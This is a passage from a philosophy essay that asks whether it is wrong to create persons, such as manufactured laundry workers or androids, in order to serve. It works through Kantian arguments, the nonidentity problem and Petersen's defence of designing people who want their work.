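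Fahmy gives a different answer, based on what we owe ourselves. Kant thought that we must not be servile, and that nobody can give up the claim to be treated as an equal. If so, a worker cannot permit her owner to ignore that claim, and he wrongs her by ignoring it even if she understood the contract and signed it freely. In another case, a poor mother agrees to become a rich man's personal slave if he will pay for her children to attend excellent schools. He has not threatened her or lied to her, yet he still seems to be using her merely as a means. Fahmy's answer explains why, while accounts based on consent alone have trouble doing so. But it depends on duties to ourselves, which many people who dislike slavery do not believe in.

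### Created to serve

Elliott Crozat's essay in Epoché Magazine applies the Formula of Humanity to the creation of servants. Crozat doubts that androids could be persons, but he assumes for the sake of argument that some are. His argument has seven steps:

1. If manufactured servants are persons, they have an absolute right that nobody use them merely as means.
2. They are persons.
3. So they have that right.
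4. Creating them only to serve our ends would be using them merely as means.
5. So creating them only to serve our ends would violate their right.
6. Violating such a right is absolutely wrong.
7. So creating them only to serve our ends is absolutely wrong.

The third, fifth and seventh steps follow from the others. The second is true of the laundry workers by stipulation, and the sixth is Kant's view that the prohibition has no exceptions. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step.

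Crozat supports it with a passage from the philosopher Kurt Baier, who thought it degrading to regard a man as merely serving a purpose. Baier wrote that this reduces him "to the level of a gadget", because we give him his tasks and goals while his own wishes count for little or nothing. Baier was objecting to the idea that God made human beings for a purpose. Crozat does not think the objection works against God, who might only be asking people to be good and leaving them free to refuse. Some manufacturers could make the same reply, because a firm could create a person in order to offer them a job they were free to turn down.

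The phrase "only to serve" can describe either why someone made a person or how someone treats her, and one can be true without the other. Suppose a firm makes a worker only to do laundry, but its directors feel ashamed when they meet her and give her a passport and some money on her first morning. Nobody has used her, even though the firm created her only to serve. Now suppose a couple make an artificial daughter because they long for a child, then sell her to a laundry when she is twenty to pay a debt. By selling her, they use her merely as a means.

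Bad motives do not always make an action wrong. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards the woman selling him coffee as a mere tool and would do anything to her that suited him. His attitude is appalling, but he does not wrong her by paying for his coffee and leaving. Similarly, farmers have often had children because they needed help with the harvest, and many of them brought those children up well.

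We can repair the fourth step by narrowing it. Anyone who creates a person intending to make her serve, whether or not she wants to, has adopted a plan to use her merely as a means, and carrying out any part of that plan is wrong. The revised argument applies to the locked laundry but not to a servant who is free to quit. Petersen thinks Kantians face a dilemma if they try to condemn that servant's maker as well.

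Crozat's second argument is from virtue. A virtuous person does not exploit anyone, and creating or using a person as a mere means is exploitation, so a virtuous person would not do it. This argument needs the same correction as the first, because it is persuasive about a maker who intends to force the created person to work, but much less so about one who intends to offer a job.

Crozat also considers how a utilitarian might reply. She could follow Bentham in denying that natural rights exist, or she could say that large benefits override them. Crozat suggests that Kantians ask her to imagine the manufactured persons outnumbering us and deciding to use us for the greater good. Most people would then find the Formula of Humanity attractive. This reversal challenges anyone who accepts the utilitarian argument only when others are forced to work, but it does not refute a consistent utilitarian,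 who would have to accept the result in both cases.

### A master who gives something up

Suppose the kind owner closes his laundry on the hottest afternoons of the year, purely for the workers' sake, at a cost of $400 a day. He may say that he cannot be using them merely as means, since he plainly cares about them for other reasons too.

The owner would be right on one natural reading of "merely". In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit suggested as a rough definition that we treat someone merely as a means if we use her and also regard her as a mere tool, whose well-being and moral claims we ignore. The owner does not regard his workers this way. If this is what Kant's principle forbids, a slaveholder could comply with it by making a few sincere sacrifices for his slaves.

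Kant's example of the false promise suggests that someone can have some concern for a person and still use him merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the man who borrows money on a false promise might care somewhat about the lender. He would not murder the lender's family, and he might not even tell the lie if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. Kant would still say that he uses the lender merely as a means in this transaction, because he takes the money without the lender's agreement to what he is really doing. In the same way, an owner who closes on hot afternoons still uses his workers merely as means when he forces them to stay on cool ones.

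A Kantian could also concede to Parfit that the owner isn't using the workers merely as means, and rely on the other half of the formula. However considerate the owner is, he is failing to treat the workers as ends in themselves, because he does not let them decide what to do with their lives.

Parfit suggested that we avoid using people merely as means if we use them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. In his sense, someone can rationally consent if she has sufficient reasons to agree, and the good of strangers can provide such reasons. If the laundry workers' labour would greatly benefit billions of people, they may have sufficient reason to agree to it. The firm would then not be using them merely as means, even while they hammer on the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about a surgeon who takes a healthy man's organs to save five patients.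 The man might have had sufficient reason to agree, but he is begging for his life. The fact that people could rationally consent cannot replace the consent they actually give or refuse.

### Workers who cannot reason

The Formula of Humanity protects beings with rational capacities, so the firm might try to avoid it by making workers who have none. Engineers could grow a worker who can lift, fold and feel heat, but whose brain is too limited for her to set ends or reflect on what she is doing. She would not be a person in Kant's sense, and the firm could claim that it may treat her as a thing.

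If the engineers damage an embryo that would have developed normally, they destroy the rational capacity that somebody would have had. *The problem of the Kantian line*, an essay on what Kantian ethics implies about beings who are not rational, treats potential as the strongest Kantian reason for valuing children who cannot yet reason, and compares them to oysters a month before the pearl harvest. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to object to the damage, although they may then have to say something similar about abortion. Damaging an adult's brain to make her docile would be worse, because she is already a person and the firm would be destroying the rational capacity it has to respect.

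Kantians find it harder to object if the engineers design the limited brain from scratch, because no rational being has lost its capacities and the worker has no potential for reason to respect. Kantians have several replies, but none is entirely satisfying.

One response, from Allen Wood and O'Neill, is that we should also respect fragments of rational nature and the conditions for it, even in beings who are not persons. This could cover the limited worker, who presumably has some memory, feeling and understanding. But it is unclear where the protection would stop, since oxygen is also a necessary condition of human reason and nobody thinks we owe it respect.

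Another reply is that the firm cannot be certain its engineers have succeeded in making workers that are not rational. It should therefore treat every worker as a person until it knows which ones are. If each worker has a one in a hundred chance of being rational, a firm with a thousand workers should expect to be enslaving about ten persons. In Čapek's play, Robot's Cramp may have been a warning that some of the robots were rational.

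Kantians can also argue that mastery makes people callous. But this argument and the one from uncertainty both give reasons to protect the worker for someone else's sake, such as that of a rational worker we have failed to recognise or a future victim of the overseer. If she is in pain, we would expect the pain itself to be a reason to stop, and a utilitarian can say this directly.

The firm's argument would also make human beings with profound intellectual disabilities available for use if they lacked rational capacity, which most people will refuse to accept. John Rawls took it as obvious that we have duties to all human beings, however severe their handicap, and thought he might have to give up his own theory of justice if it could not be extended to them. A Kantian who agrees should look for a wider account of whom we can wrong. I would not let a company use disabled people even if it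 had bred them for that purpose, and it is hard to see why growing them in a tank would make a difference.

Engineering workers so that they cannot set ends or choose means also has a practical limit. A worker who can notice that a machine is overheating, decide which order is urgent and teach a newcomer the job is already doing both. The more thoroughly the engineers remove these abilities, the less reason the firm has to use her instead of a machine.

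### Kant's own record

Kant did not apply his argument against slavery to the slavery of his own time, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of the argument. He also explicitly allowed one form of slavery, in which a court punishes a criminal by making him another person's property, to be used as a thing. Kant thought that such a criminal had lost his civil personality, meaning his standing as a member of the state, through his own act.

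A newly made worker has broken no law, but a government friendly to the firm could make it a crime to leave one's employer and then sentence workers who leave to the laundry, which would bring them under this exception. After the American Civil War, southern states leased convicts, most of them Black and many convicted of trivial offences, to mines and plantations. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Formula of Humanity. If dignity has no equivalent, it is not clear how a verdict could turn a person into property, and most Kantians today would drop the exception.

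Kant condoned Atlantic slavery in some of his earlier work. According to Kleingeld, he defended a racial hierarchy until the mid-1790s, and in his lectures he calmly discussed which Africans were most suitable as slaves. In 1788, the year he published the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he cited an anti-abolitionist tract with approval. Kleingeld thinks he later changed his mind. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he called the Caribbean sugar islands the place of "the cruelest and most calculated slavery", and he developed a new category of right covering relations between states and foreign peoples.

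Lu-Adler reads the same passages less generously, because Kant called slavery cruel but never clearly said that enslaved people have a right to be free. His complaint about the sugar islands was partly that they trained sailors for European wars. By contrast, Louis de Jaucourt had argued in the French *Encyclopédie* in 1765 that enslaved Africans kept their natural right to freedom wherever they went, that judges should declare them free, and that the colonies deserved to perish if they could not survive without slavery.

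Charles Mills drew a more radical conclusion from Kant's racism, arguing that Kant meant his principles to apply fully only to white men and that we should interpret them that way. Kleingeld replies that we could then no longer use Kant's own principle to condemn him. Kant wrote that people of all races share the essential characteristics of human beings, and he based the prohibition on mere use on our rational nature. As worded, these claims contradict his acceptance of slavery. But Kleingeld also warns against forgetting that Kant used general words such as "human being" and still did not apply the principle to people he was disposed to overlook.

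That warning matters for manufactured workers, since the firm will probably say that it respects all human beings but that its products are not human beings. Lu-Adler's explanation of Kant's silence raises another problem for these workers. Kant thought that people could fully secure their rights only as members of a state with public laws. European states recognised enslaved Africans only as property, which left them outside the system that was supposed to protect everyone's freedom. He similarly said that a child born outside marriage had stolen into the commonwealth like contraband, so the state could ignore its existence. A manufactured worker with no parents and no papers would be in much the same position.

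This may be what Kant would have concluded, but his theory supports a better answer. The innate right to freedom does not depend on anyone granting it. Kant also held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to come together under public law. The workers live in the same town as the owners and wash their sheets, so the town has a duty to bring them under its laws as persons. Until it does, the firm cannot justify keeping them by their lack of papers.

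## Can someone be wronged by the act that gave them life?

Suppose the town does give the laundry workers papers, and one of them walks out after ten years and takes the firm to court. She complains that it kept her locked up and that it created her in order to do so. The firm's lawyer has little defense for the confinement. He is more confident about her creation, because the firm would not have made her if it had not planned to enslave her, and she admits she is glad to be alive.

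### The maker's defence

The lawyer's argument has six steps:

1. If the firm had not planned to enslave this worker, she would never have existed.
2. Her life has been worth living, even in the laundry.
3. So creating her did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. Creating her did not make anybody else worse off either.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
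6. So it was not wrong to create her.

The fifth step is the person-affecting principle, used here to test whether an act is wrong, not to rank populations. If the principle is true, it is hard to see why creating her was wrong, although it certainly seems wrong. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem because a person created with a better start in life would not have been identical to her.

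A utilitarian can reject the principle and say that the firm should have made a free worker instead. But Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, point out that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. The worker thinks the firm wronged her, and showing that it could have made a happier worker instead doesn't establish that.

As Bales explains, either of two views supports the lawyer's third step. Some philosophers think that nobody can compare a person's life with her never existing, in which case creating her cannot have made her worse off. Others think the comparison makes sense, and that a life worth living is no worse for her than never existing.

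His first step usually rests on facts about conception. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had waited a month, they would almost certainly have had a different child. But a manufacturer that works from a stored DNA design could perhaps have made the same woman and given her a free life. In that case, the firm could say only that it would not have done so. This is a poor excuse, because a passer-by who pulls a drowning man out of a river and breaks his fingers for fun cannot defend himself by saying that he would otherwise have walked on.

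David Heyd might accept even the poor excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of his remarks suggest that makers who were free not to create a person do not make her worse off by giving her a worse life than they could have. He also thinks that creating someone cannot harm her, even if her life will be miserable. Few people will want to go that far. The firm has a better case if it grew this worker from a unique batch of cells prepared to fill a slaveholder's order, and nobody would or could have made her for any other reason.

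Even then, the defence covers only her creation, because the firm could have freed the same woman as soon as she left the tank.

### The couple and the yacht

The best-known case of this kind comes from Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 for a slave. They sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth, and they do so. As Bales notes, Kavka stipulates that the couple were not otherwise planning to have children.

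Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells the story in more detail. The couple want the money for a yacht, and they know when they sign that they cannot back out. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened, and the boy grows up with a life he would call worth living. He doesn't wish he had never been born, though he would be much better off free.

Kavka called what the couple do outrageous. He was responding to an argument that Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz had discovered independently. Very small changes in the conditions of conception affect who will be born, so our policies today help determine who will exist in the future. It seems to follow that we have no obligation to promote the welfare of anyone beyond the next few generations, since those people would not exist if we had acted differently. The couple can defend themselves with the same reasoning,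 and if it excuses them, it is probably flawed.

The couple would otherwise have had no child, so we cannot explain what they did wrong by saying that they should have had a luckier one. Kazez also sets aside the sale of the boy, which is obviously wrong, and asks only about the decision to create him. She thinks that a good explanation should not imply that parents must have the best-off child they can, that anyone must have children, or that enslaved Americans who had children before abolition acted wrongly.

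### Creation as a mere means

Kavka proposed amending Kant's categorical imperative, the supreme moral principle that Kant thought the Formula of Humanity expressed. As Hurley and Weinberg quote it, the amended version forbids "treating rational beings or their creation as a means only", and not as ends in themselves. Kant's formula protects rational beings, and there is none to protect before a child is conceived, but Kavka's version applies directly to the decision to create one. The couple create a rational being only for the money, so they violate it, as does the firm.

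Under Kavka's amendment, the couple act wrongly even if the child never becomes a slave. Suppose the wealthy man dies a week before the birth, and the couple decide to keep the boy and bring him up well. They still acted wrongly when they conceived him. That is a plausible judgement about the couple, but the boy would have little ground for complaint.

Ordinary parents also have children partly to make themselves happy. When asked whether this violates Kant's imperative, Cholbi (2017) called the question tricky. Having a child for one's own happiness looks like using the child, but the imperative only forbids treating humanity merely as a means. Under Kant's wording, parents could perhaps reply that there was no humanity to mistreat before the child existed. Kavka's wording rules out that reply, so they have to argue that they are not treating the child or its creation only as a means.

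Most parents can do this. They hope that a child will make them happy, but they also want him to have a good life and expect him to have ends of his own. David Wasserman, whose view Hurley and Weinberg discuss, says that parents' reasons for having children need not be selfless, as long as they include concern for the child's own good. But under Kavka's principle, a king who fathers a son only to secure the succession has acted wrongly, even if he adores the boy from birth. Many people would judge him less severely.

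Kant's own remarks may imply an even harsher view of parents. *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) interprets the duty of care that Kant gave parents as an attempt to compensate for the guilt of having created the child. On this interpretation, Kant's reasoning supports an argument against having children at all, and he avoids that conclusion only by appealing to purposes in nature. A principle that condemned every birth could not explain what is special about the couple with the yacht, whereas the word "only" in Kavka's principle at least separates them from most other parents.

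The amendment also seems to miss some cases. Kazez imagines two states. One enslaves everyone born there when they turn 18, and the other leaves everyone born there free. A couple from the free state are visiting the slave state. They want a child and have no contraception with them. If they wait until they get home, they will have a different child, and they reason that a child conceived now will have a life worth living despite his slavery. They don't intend to use the child conceived now for anything, but Kazez thinks they would still be making a moral mistake.

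Hurley and Weinberg use "mere means" more broadly, so their account could cover this case. For them, we treat someone as a mere means whenever we discount her moral claims, even if violating those claims is only a side effect of what we are trying to do. The visiting couple discount their future child's claim to be free. To apply this account, as with Fahmy's similar one, we would have to know what claims a person could have against the people who decided to create her.

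### Wronging someone without leaving her worse off

In 1986, James Woodward argued that people have specific rights that do not reduce to an interest in being as well off as possible. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a ticket to a Black woman because of her race, and the flight crashes, killing everyone on board. The airline's refusal saved her life, but it also violated her right not to suffer racial discrimination.

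An act can wrong someone even when the person doing it expects it to benefit them. This answers a possible objection from the firm's lawyer, that the airline had no idea the plane would crash, whereas the firm expected its worker to have a life worth living. Hurley and Weinberg describe a surgeon who anaesthetises a woman in her sleep and operates to improve her appearance. She likes the result, as he knew she would, but he has still wronged her. Bales gives a milder example, in which a husband changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is in the restroom at a restaurant. He may leave her no worse off, and perhaps better off, but he has made a decision that was hers to make.

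These examples show that the person-affecting principle is false as the lawyer stated it, but they do not yet show that the firm wronged the worker by creating her. The husband in the restaurant overrode his wife's choice of dinner, whereas the worker had not chosen anything when the firm started the tank. The lawyer could therefore retreat to a narrower principle, that creating someone is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. He would need to explain why creation should be an exception, but his opponents also need to say which right creating someone could violate.

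The fact that the worker did not exist when the firm made its decision does not rule out the firm having wronged them. Hurley and Weinberg compare this case to the law of negligence. If a company carelessly pollutes your drinking water and you fall ill, it makes no difference whether you had been born when the pollution began, because the company should have taken care to protect whoever would be drinking the water.

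According to Bales, Doran Smolkin's view is roughly that an act wrongs the person it creates if it gives her a life that lacks some of the central goods needed for flourishing. One of these goods is autonomy, which a slave's life lacks, so the couple wrong the boy by creating him, even though he has other goods and is glad to be alive. Feng (2024), in *A Rights-Based Solution to the Non-identity Problem*, defends a similar right to a reasonable chance of a life of normal quality, and argues that it fits well with established human rights, including the right not to be held in slavery.

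In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman describes human life as a predicament. He holds that parents who throw someone into it must give due consideration to the importance of humanity, and that the child has a birthright to this consideration. If they fail to give it, they wrong whichever child they have, even though they had no particular child in mind. Velleman compares them to people who save money by skipping safety measures. If an accident happens, those people have wronged the victim, even if he was already dying of something else and lost almost nothing.

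Smolkin and Velleman may disagree about a worker whom the police free on her first morning. On Smolkin's account, she probably has no complaint about her creation, because her life need not lack autonomy. On Velleman's, the firm had already treated humanity with contempt when it switched on the tank. If the firm enslaves her as planned, both accounts support her complaint.

Velleman's birthright is more demanding than it needs to be. He says we must give whichever children we have the best start we could give any children, and so must have the children we can give that start. A woman who expects to be richer and calmer in three years might then have to wait to have a child, which is close to the requirement Kazez wanted to avoid. Smolkin's account avoids this consequence, because a life can contain all the central goods without the best possible start.

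### Does being glad to be alive waive the complaint?

Parfit doubted that rights could solve the problem. In one of his cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Her child seems to have a right to a better start in life, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child. Parfit argued that if this child is glad to be alive, he would waive the right. Parfit later compared the case to that of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. The surgeon does not violate her rights, since we can safely assume she would have agreed. The lawyer can say the same about the worker, who would presumably have agreed to the laundry if the alternative was never existing.

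Hurley and Weinberg reply that being glad about an act afterwards is not the same as consenting to it. Somebody who redecorates your living room while you are climbing in the Himalayas violates your rights, even if he matches your taste perfectly and you would have agreed. Parfit's surgeon is different because he acts on his patient's behalf and does not discount any claim of hers. If he operated on unconscious patients only to practise his skills, he might well wrong them even when they benefited. The firm is more like this second surgeon, because it did not start the tank for the worker's sake.

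The terms of the imaginary agreement are also unfair. Hurley and Weinberg describe the choice facing some created people as a threat: "Your life with a serious disability or your life!" The firm offers the worker a life in the laundry or no life at all, and it has set these terms for its own profit. A robbery victim may sensibly hand over her purse, but nobody concludes that she has given the robber permission to take it. Kavka had similarly noted that an agreement someone would make under such pressure need not be fair.

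Feng gives an example in which a person comes to welcome a terrible wrong. James is an alcoholic with a gambling addiction when a court convicts him of murder on the word of a racially biased eyewitness. He spends ten years on death row before DNA evidence clears him. The experience gives him a passion for social justice, and he becomes a successful writer. He is sincerely glad it happened, but this does not mean he has waived the rights that his imprisonment violated.

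Velleman tries to explain how someone can consistently be glad to have been born and complain about it. The son of a fourteen-year-old can tell her, "I'm glad that I was born, but you were wrong". He is thankful to exist because he is attached to himself when he thinks of himself directly, but when he thinks of himself as a child born to a fourteen-year-old, he can see that she should not have had a child. His attachment could not have been a reason for her to conceive him, because it did not exist until he did. It is also nearly unavoidable once he exists, so Velleman thinks it rather cruel to count it in favour of creating him.

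Velleman also doubts that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning when we are deciding whether to create someone. The worker halfway through learning to read has a reason to go on living, because finishing would make her life better. It doesn't follow that she had a reason to come into existence and start. If Velleman is right, the second step of the lawyer's argument is less clear than it looks. He may be too sceptical, since most of us can recognise a life so full of agony that it would be wrong to create it, and a life worth living is presumably one that is much better than that.

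Parfit's argument contains another objection, which does not depend on consent. A right seems pointless if respecting it could never benefit its holder. Some people could not have been born without a particular genetic disease, so respecting their right not to be born with it would mean that they never existed. This is a real difficulty for rights against being born with a disease, but it is less serious for a right against slavery, because nothing in the worker's biology requires her to be enslaved. Even if the firm needed a slaveholder's order to pay for making her, it could have freed her afterwards, and respecting her right not to be a slave would then have benefited her greatly.

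### Parents who are slaves themselves

If the couple violate the boy's rights by conceiving a child who will be a slave, it may seem that an enslaved couple who cannot escape do so as well, since any child they have will be born into slavery. Most people do not want to say that these parents wrong their child. Kazez finds the case difficult and wonders whether having children under slavery was defensible or only understandable.

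Hallie Liberto distinguishes between the two couples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her account, the couple in Kavka's story wrongfully exploit their child because they treat him unfairly compared with people who already exist. They would not think of selling a neighbour to pay for a yacht, but they are willing to make a new person and sell him. In the case of the enslaved couple, it is the slaveholders who exploit the child, not the parents.

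Exploitation can also be wrong when its victim agrees to it, so the boy's gladness does not excuse the couple. A desperate worker may willingly accept less than the minimum wage, but she cannot legally waive her right to it, because her employer could then demand the waiver from everyone who needed a job. A firm that could offer people existence in exchange for their rights would have an even stronger bargaining position.

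It is harder to condemn Kazez's visiting couple on Liberto's account, because they gain nothing from their child's slavery. It may help to add Bales's suggestion that a maker wrongs the person created only if the maker is responsible for the goods that person lacks. The enslaved parents did not enslave anybody, and they have a strong right to have and raise children, which is one of the main things that give people's lives meaning. The visitors did not set up slavery either, but they could easily have conceived a child at home in a free state, which an enslaved couple cannot do. Hurley and Weinberg consider an easy alternative relevant to whether would-be parents have been negligent.

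The firm does badly on all these points. It set up the slavery and profits from it, and it could have avoided enslaving anyone by buying machines. It also cannot appeal to a right to have children, because it was never going to be anyone's parent.

### A harm that comes with a gift

Some philosophers reject the lawyer's assumption that an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Seana Shiffrin imagines that somebody drops a gold bar from the sky as a present, and it hits you on the head. You may be better off overall because you now own the gold, but the blow has still harmed you. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that an act harms someone if it causes her pain, disease or an early death, even if she would not otherwise have existed. On views like these, the firm may have harmed the worker by creating her for a life of confinement and exhaustion,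 even if the rest of her life is good enough to compensate.

Every human life contains pain, which is a problem for Harman's account. Feng describes a healthy couple who pass every medical test before having a baby, but their daughter turns out to have a painful disease that nobody could have predicted. Harman's account implies that they harmed her by conceiving her, and that this would be wrong unless they had a justification. Most people think they did nothing that needed justifying. We could restrict the account to particularly serious harms, which would surely include slavery, but we would then need a way to decide which other harms count.

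Kazez tries to explain the wrong by weighing the good in the boy's life against the bad. The couple know that he will have a great many miserable moments, and Kazez thinks a slight surplus of happy ones does not justify causing that misery. She imagines a mother who becomes both wildly fun and wildly nasty when she skips her medicine. Skipping it would be unacceptable even if her children ended up with one more minute of fun than of misery.

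A commenter on Kazez's post objects that she is counting the boy's suffering twice, because a life worth living is already one in which the good outweighs the bad. Kazez can answer that causing suffering requires a benefit that does more than just outweigh it. But her example is closer to what the master does than to what the couple do. The mother could take her medicine and spare the same children the nastiness, just as the master could free the boy tomorrow. At the time of conception, the couple had no way to give that boy a better life.

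It is also debatable whether creating someone causes the hardships she later suffers. Matthew Hanser thinks it does in some of these cases but not others. The master, not the couple, held the boy captive for twenty years, and could have stopped on any of those days. Still, the couple arranged for it to happen and took the money, which seems enough to make them partly responsible. If the firm is both maker and owner, it cannot shift any of the blame to a separate owner.

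### Accepting that the couple did nothing wrong

David Boonin accepts the lawyer's conclusion. He thinks it is not wrong to create a person whose life is worth living and who could not otherwise have existed, including the slave child. He explains our outrage by saying that we find it hard to keep the unusual features of the case in mind. When somebody's life is going badly, it is usually because someone or something has made him worse off. We respond as if the boy's creation had made him worse off, when it hasn't.

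This may be right about some people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think such choices are wrong. Bales also thinks we have good reason to trust our judgement here, because people have reflected on human slavery for a long time. He says his own judgement is just as strong if we assume the couple could not have had any other child.

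Boonin could offer another explanation, that we are horrified by the thought of the couple handing over a newborn baby. The story is much less horrifying in the version where the buyer dies and the couple bring the boy up well, which suggests that much of our reaction is to the enslaving and not the creating. But the couple's plan still seems wrong in that version, and it is hard to explain why using the person-affecting principle. The same problem arises when a man hires an assassin who never turns up. Nobody else is worse off, yet hardly anyone would say that the man did nothing wrong.

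Even if Boonin is right, the firm would gain little, because it would still have to let the worker leave on her first morning and work for another laundry if she chose.

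## Is it permissible if the workers are designed to want the work?

Suppose the firm designs a worker who loves laundry, offers her a job and leaves the doors unlocked. She chooses to stay, and on Mondays she comes in early to wash the hotels' weekend sheets. Petersen thinks it could be permissible to make and employ her.

Petersen thinks slavery is never permissible. He is mainly concerned with a worker whose maker decided, before she existed, what she would want. He spends little time on persons who choose service from many possible careers, as some people choose to devote their lives to saving whales. He imagines a Robot Volunteer Corps of such persons and thinks it needs no defence.

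An essay from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out his argument in four steps:

1. Other things being equal, it is not wrong for a person to satisfy her deepest desires.
2. We could create a person whose deepest desire was to serve our needs.
3. We could give her the opportunity to do so.
4. So, other things being equal, it is not wrong to create such a person.

The qualification excludes desires such as a deep desire to kill. The first step is about letting people have what they want, which is a good reason to give the launderer a job once she exists. The last step is about creating her, and it needs more argument because the kindness of satisfying a desire doesn't show that it was all right to give her that desire.

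In a 2007 paper, Petersen answered the objection that his argument would also permit engineering human servants. He went through the main ethical theories and argued that each either fails to explain what is wrong with engineering such servants or explains it in a way that does not apply to robots. The second answer can't be used to defend the laundry, because its workers consist of human-like tissue. If a theory does condemn engineering human servants, it probably condemns engineering these workers too.

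### The dog that loves to fetch

Petersen also defends employing a willing servant by comparison with his Labrador, which was bred to enjoy fetching. He thinks stopping the dog from fetching would be unkind, and that turning a pet dog loose to fend for itself would be worse than keeping it.

Petersen then asks us to imagine a much more intelligent retriever with the same desires. It might study the wind and the current before swimming out for a stick. He thinks letting it fetch would still not be obviously wrong. We would find such a life dull, but only because we aren't wired to enjoy fetching. He thinks such a dog is possible because many philosophers of mind see intelligence as roughly the ability to adapt in pursuit of goals, whatever those goals are. Our own tastes can look just as arbitrary from outside. In one of Douglas Adams's comic novels, a ship's computer cannot understand why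 a human wants the taste of dried leaves boiled in water.

Bales replies that a Labrador is not a willing servant in the relevant sense, because it wants many things that have nothing to do with us and often wants to keep fetching after its owner has had enough. Bales adds that respecting a dog's agency probably requires much less than respecting a person's, and would rather test our judgements on human beings than on imaginary dogs.

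The first reply works only against some designs. Bales discusses what he calls mere servants, who have no desires unrelated to their service. But the firm could make a launderer who, quite like the Labrador, had other desires too. She might enjoy swimming and gossip, and happily go on ironing even when no customer needed more sheets.

The second reply is harder to avoid. Treating a dog well includes putting it on a lead near traffic and deciding where it will live, but Petersen would not let anyone keep a person this way. If a retriever were intelligent enough to learn that breeders made it enjoy retrieving so that hunters could recover dead ducks, it might reasonably ask what right they had to choose for it. The analogy makes it plausible that we may let a willing worker work, but it does much less to justify creating her.

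### Which button would be wrong?

Petersen uses the Person-o-Matic to defend creating workers who want their work. He starts with buttons that are hard to object to and moves in small steps towards the one that produces a person who wants to do laundry.

Suppose a couple who cannot conceive give the machine their DNA. It combines the two sets partly at random, grows the embryo in an artificial uterus and delivers an infant. The couple might have had a child like this anyway, and the method is similar to in vitro fertilisation followed by surrogacy. Petersen thinks that when people call something like this unnatural, they often mean only that it is new enough to make them uncomfortable.

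The next buttons make "enhanced" people. One gives immunity to common diseases and another makes tobacco unappealing, while others add an unusual love of green vegetables, mathematics or sculpture. Parents work hard to encourage such tastes, and we usually praise them for it. Petersen argues that building in these tastes would not make a person less free. Evolution could eventually produce people who are born with the same tastes, and we would have no reason to call them unfree. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them, and it would be odd if the copy were less free than the original.

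Another button makes a person who enjoys nothing more than making other people happy. Evolution could produce her too, and Petersen considers her a dedicated servant to everyone around her. The last buttons make people who love looking after your children in particular, keeping sewers clean or doing laundry. Petersen thinks the launderer and the sculptor should be equally free if the launderer's craving for laundry is no stronger than the sculptor's craving to sculpt, so we cannot use freedom as grounds for objecting to only one of them.

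In *We should not make human-like AI*, Pruss (2026) argues against making digital persons for any purpose, even so that they can live their own free lives. He reasons that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person to serve our purposes treats her as a mere means.

This seems too strong. Couples who plan a pregnancy usually have purposes too, such as giving their daughter a brother. Pruss could say that parents do not manufacture their children, but the first button leaves the child's character to chance, much as conception does. A maker also seems to impose nothing on someone by intending her to live as she likes.

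Pruss also argues that choosing a person's basic purposes is a form of control nobody has a right to. This argument would allow the first button but rule out the love of sculpture. Navon (2023), in *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar conclusion by Maciej Musiał, who thinks the only moral way to give artificial persons desires is at random, as nature gives us ours. Chomanski's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) objects to programming obedient servants because doing so would be manipulative even if it did no harm. Musiał argues in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* that this objection applies to many kinds of artificial person besides servants.

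But leaving someone's desires to chance can fail to respect her. If a maker knows that some random settings produce a craving for heroin and can easily exclude them, it would be careless not to. If so, makers may have some choice over what a person will want. It seems to matter more whom the choice is for. A maker excludes the craving for heroin for the person's own sake, whereas the firm gives the launderer a love of linen for the sake of its business. Even if this makes her happy, she might have been equally happy with any other desire the firm could satisfy, and it chose this one because it needed laundry done.

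Petersen's argument from evolution does not remove this difference. The copy may be exactly as free as the original, but the firm has plans for the copy, whereas the original evolved without any plan. Intent can matter morally even when the outcome is the same, which is why throwing a tile at someone is assault even if a tile falling off a roof would have caused the same bruise.

Someone could therefore object as soon as makers choose desires for other people's benefit. Bales objects even to the button for general kindness, because he thinks it wrong to create people as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". Petersen gives a good example in support of the opposite view, a person designed to long to help find a cure for cancer. We would create her for our own benefit, but she would probably have a splendid life, and few people would think we had wronged her.

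The example suggests that making someone for a self-interested reason does not by itself wrong her. If the launderer has a complaint that the cancer researcher lacks, it is probably about how the firm uses her or the kind of life it gave her.

### The dilemma for Kantians

Petersen argues that Kantians cannot object to the firm's use of the launderer, whether or not she has the potential for autonomy. In Kant's strict sense, autonomy means governing oneself by a moral law that comes from one's own reason. If she has this potential, the firm does no wrong by letting her pursue clean laundry as an end, and it would be wrong to stop her. If she lacks it because of how the firm programmed her, we cannot wrong her by having her do our laundry, just as we cannot wrong a washing machine.

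The second half of the dilemma is about a different sort of worker. Petersen himself says that a person must plausibly be able to reflect on her desires and endorse or reject them. A being with no potential for autonomy presumably could not do this, so it would not be a person. Kantians have trouble explaining what would be wrong with using such a being, but that does not help the firm justify employing a person.

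The dilemma also leaves out a worker who is autonomous in most matters but cannot consider quitting. Suppose she keeps her promises, organises the rota and argues well about politics, but her attention drifts back to the linen whenever she begins to wonder about leaving. She has the potential for autonomy, so the firm can wrong her, and it has prevented her from using that potential on the question that matters most to its profits. Petersen would presumably say that she is not really free to quit. If so, it is not enough for the firm to let her quit, because the designers must also leave her able to think about quitting.

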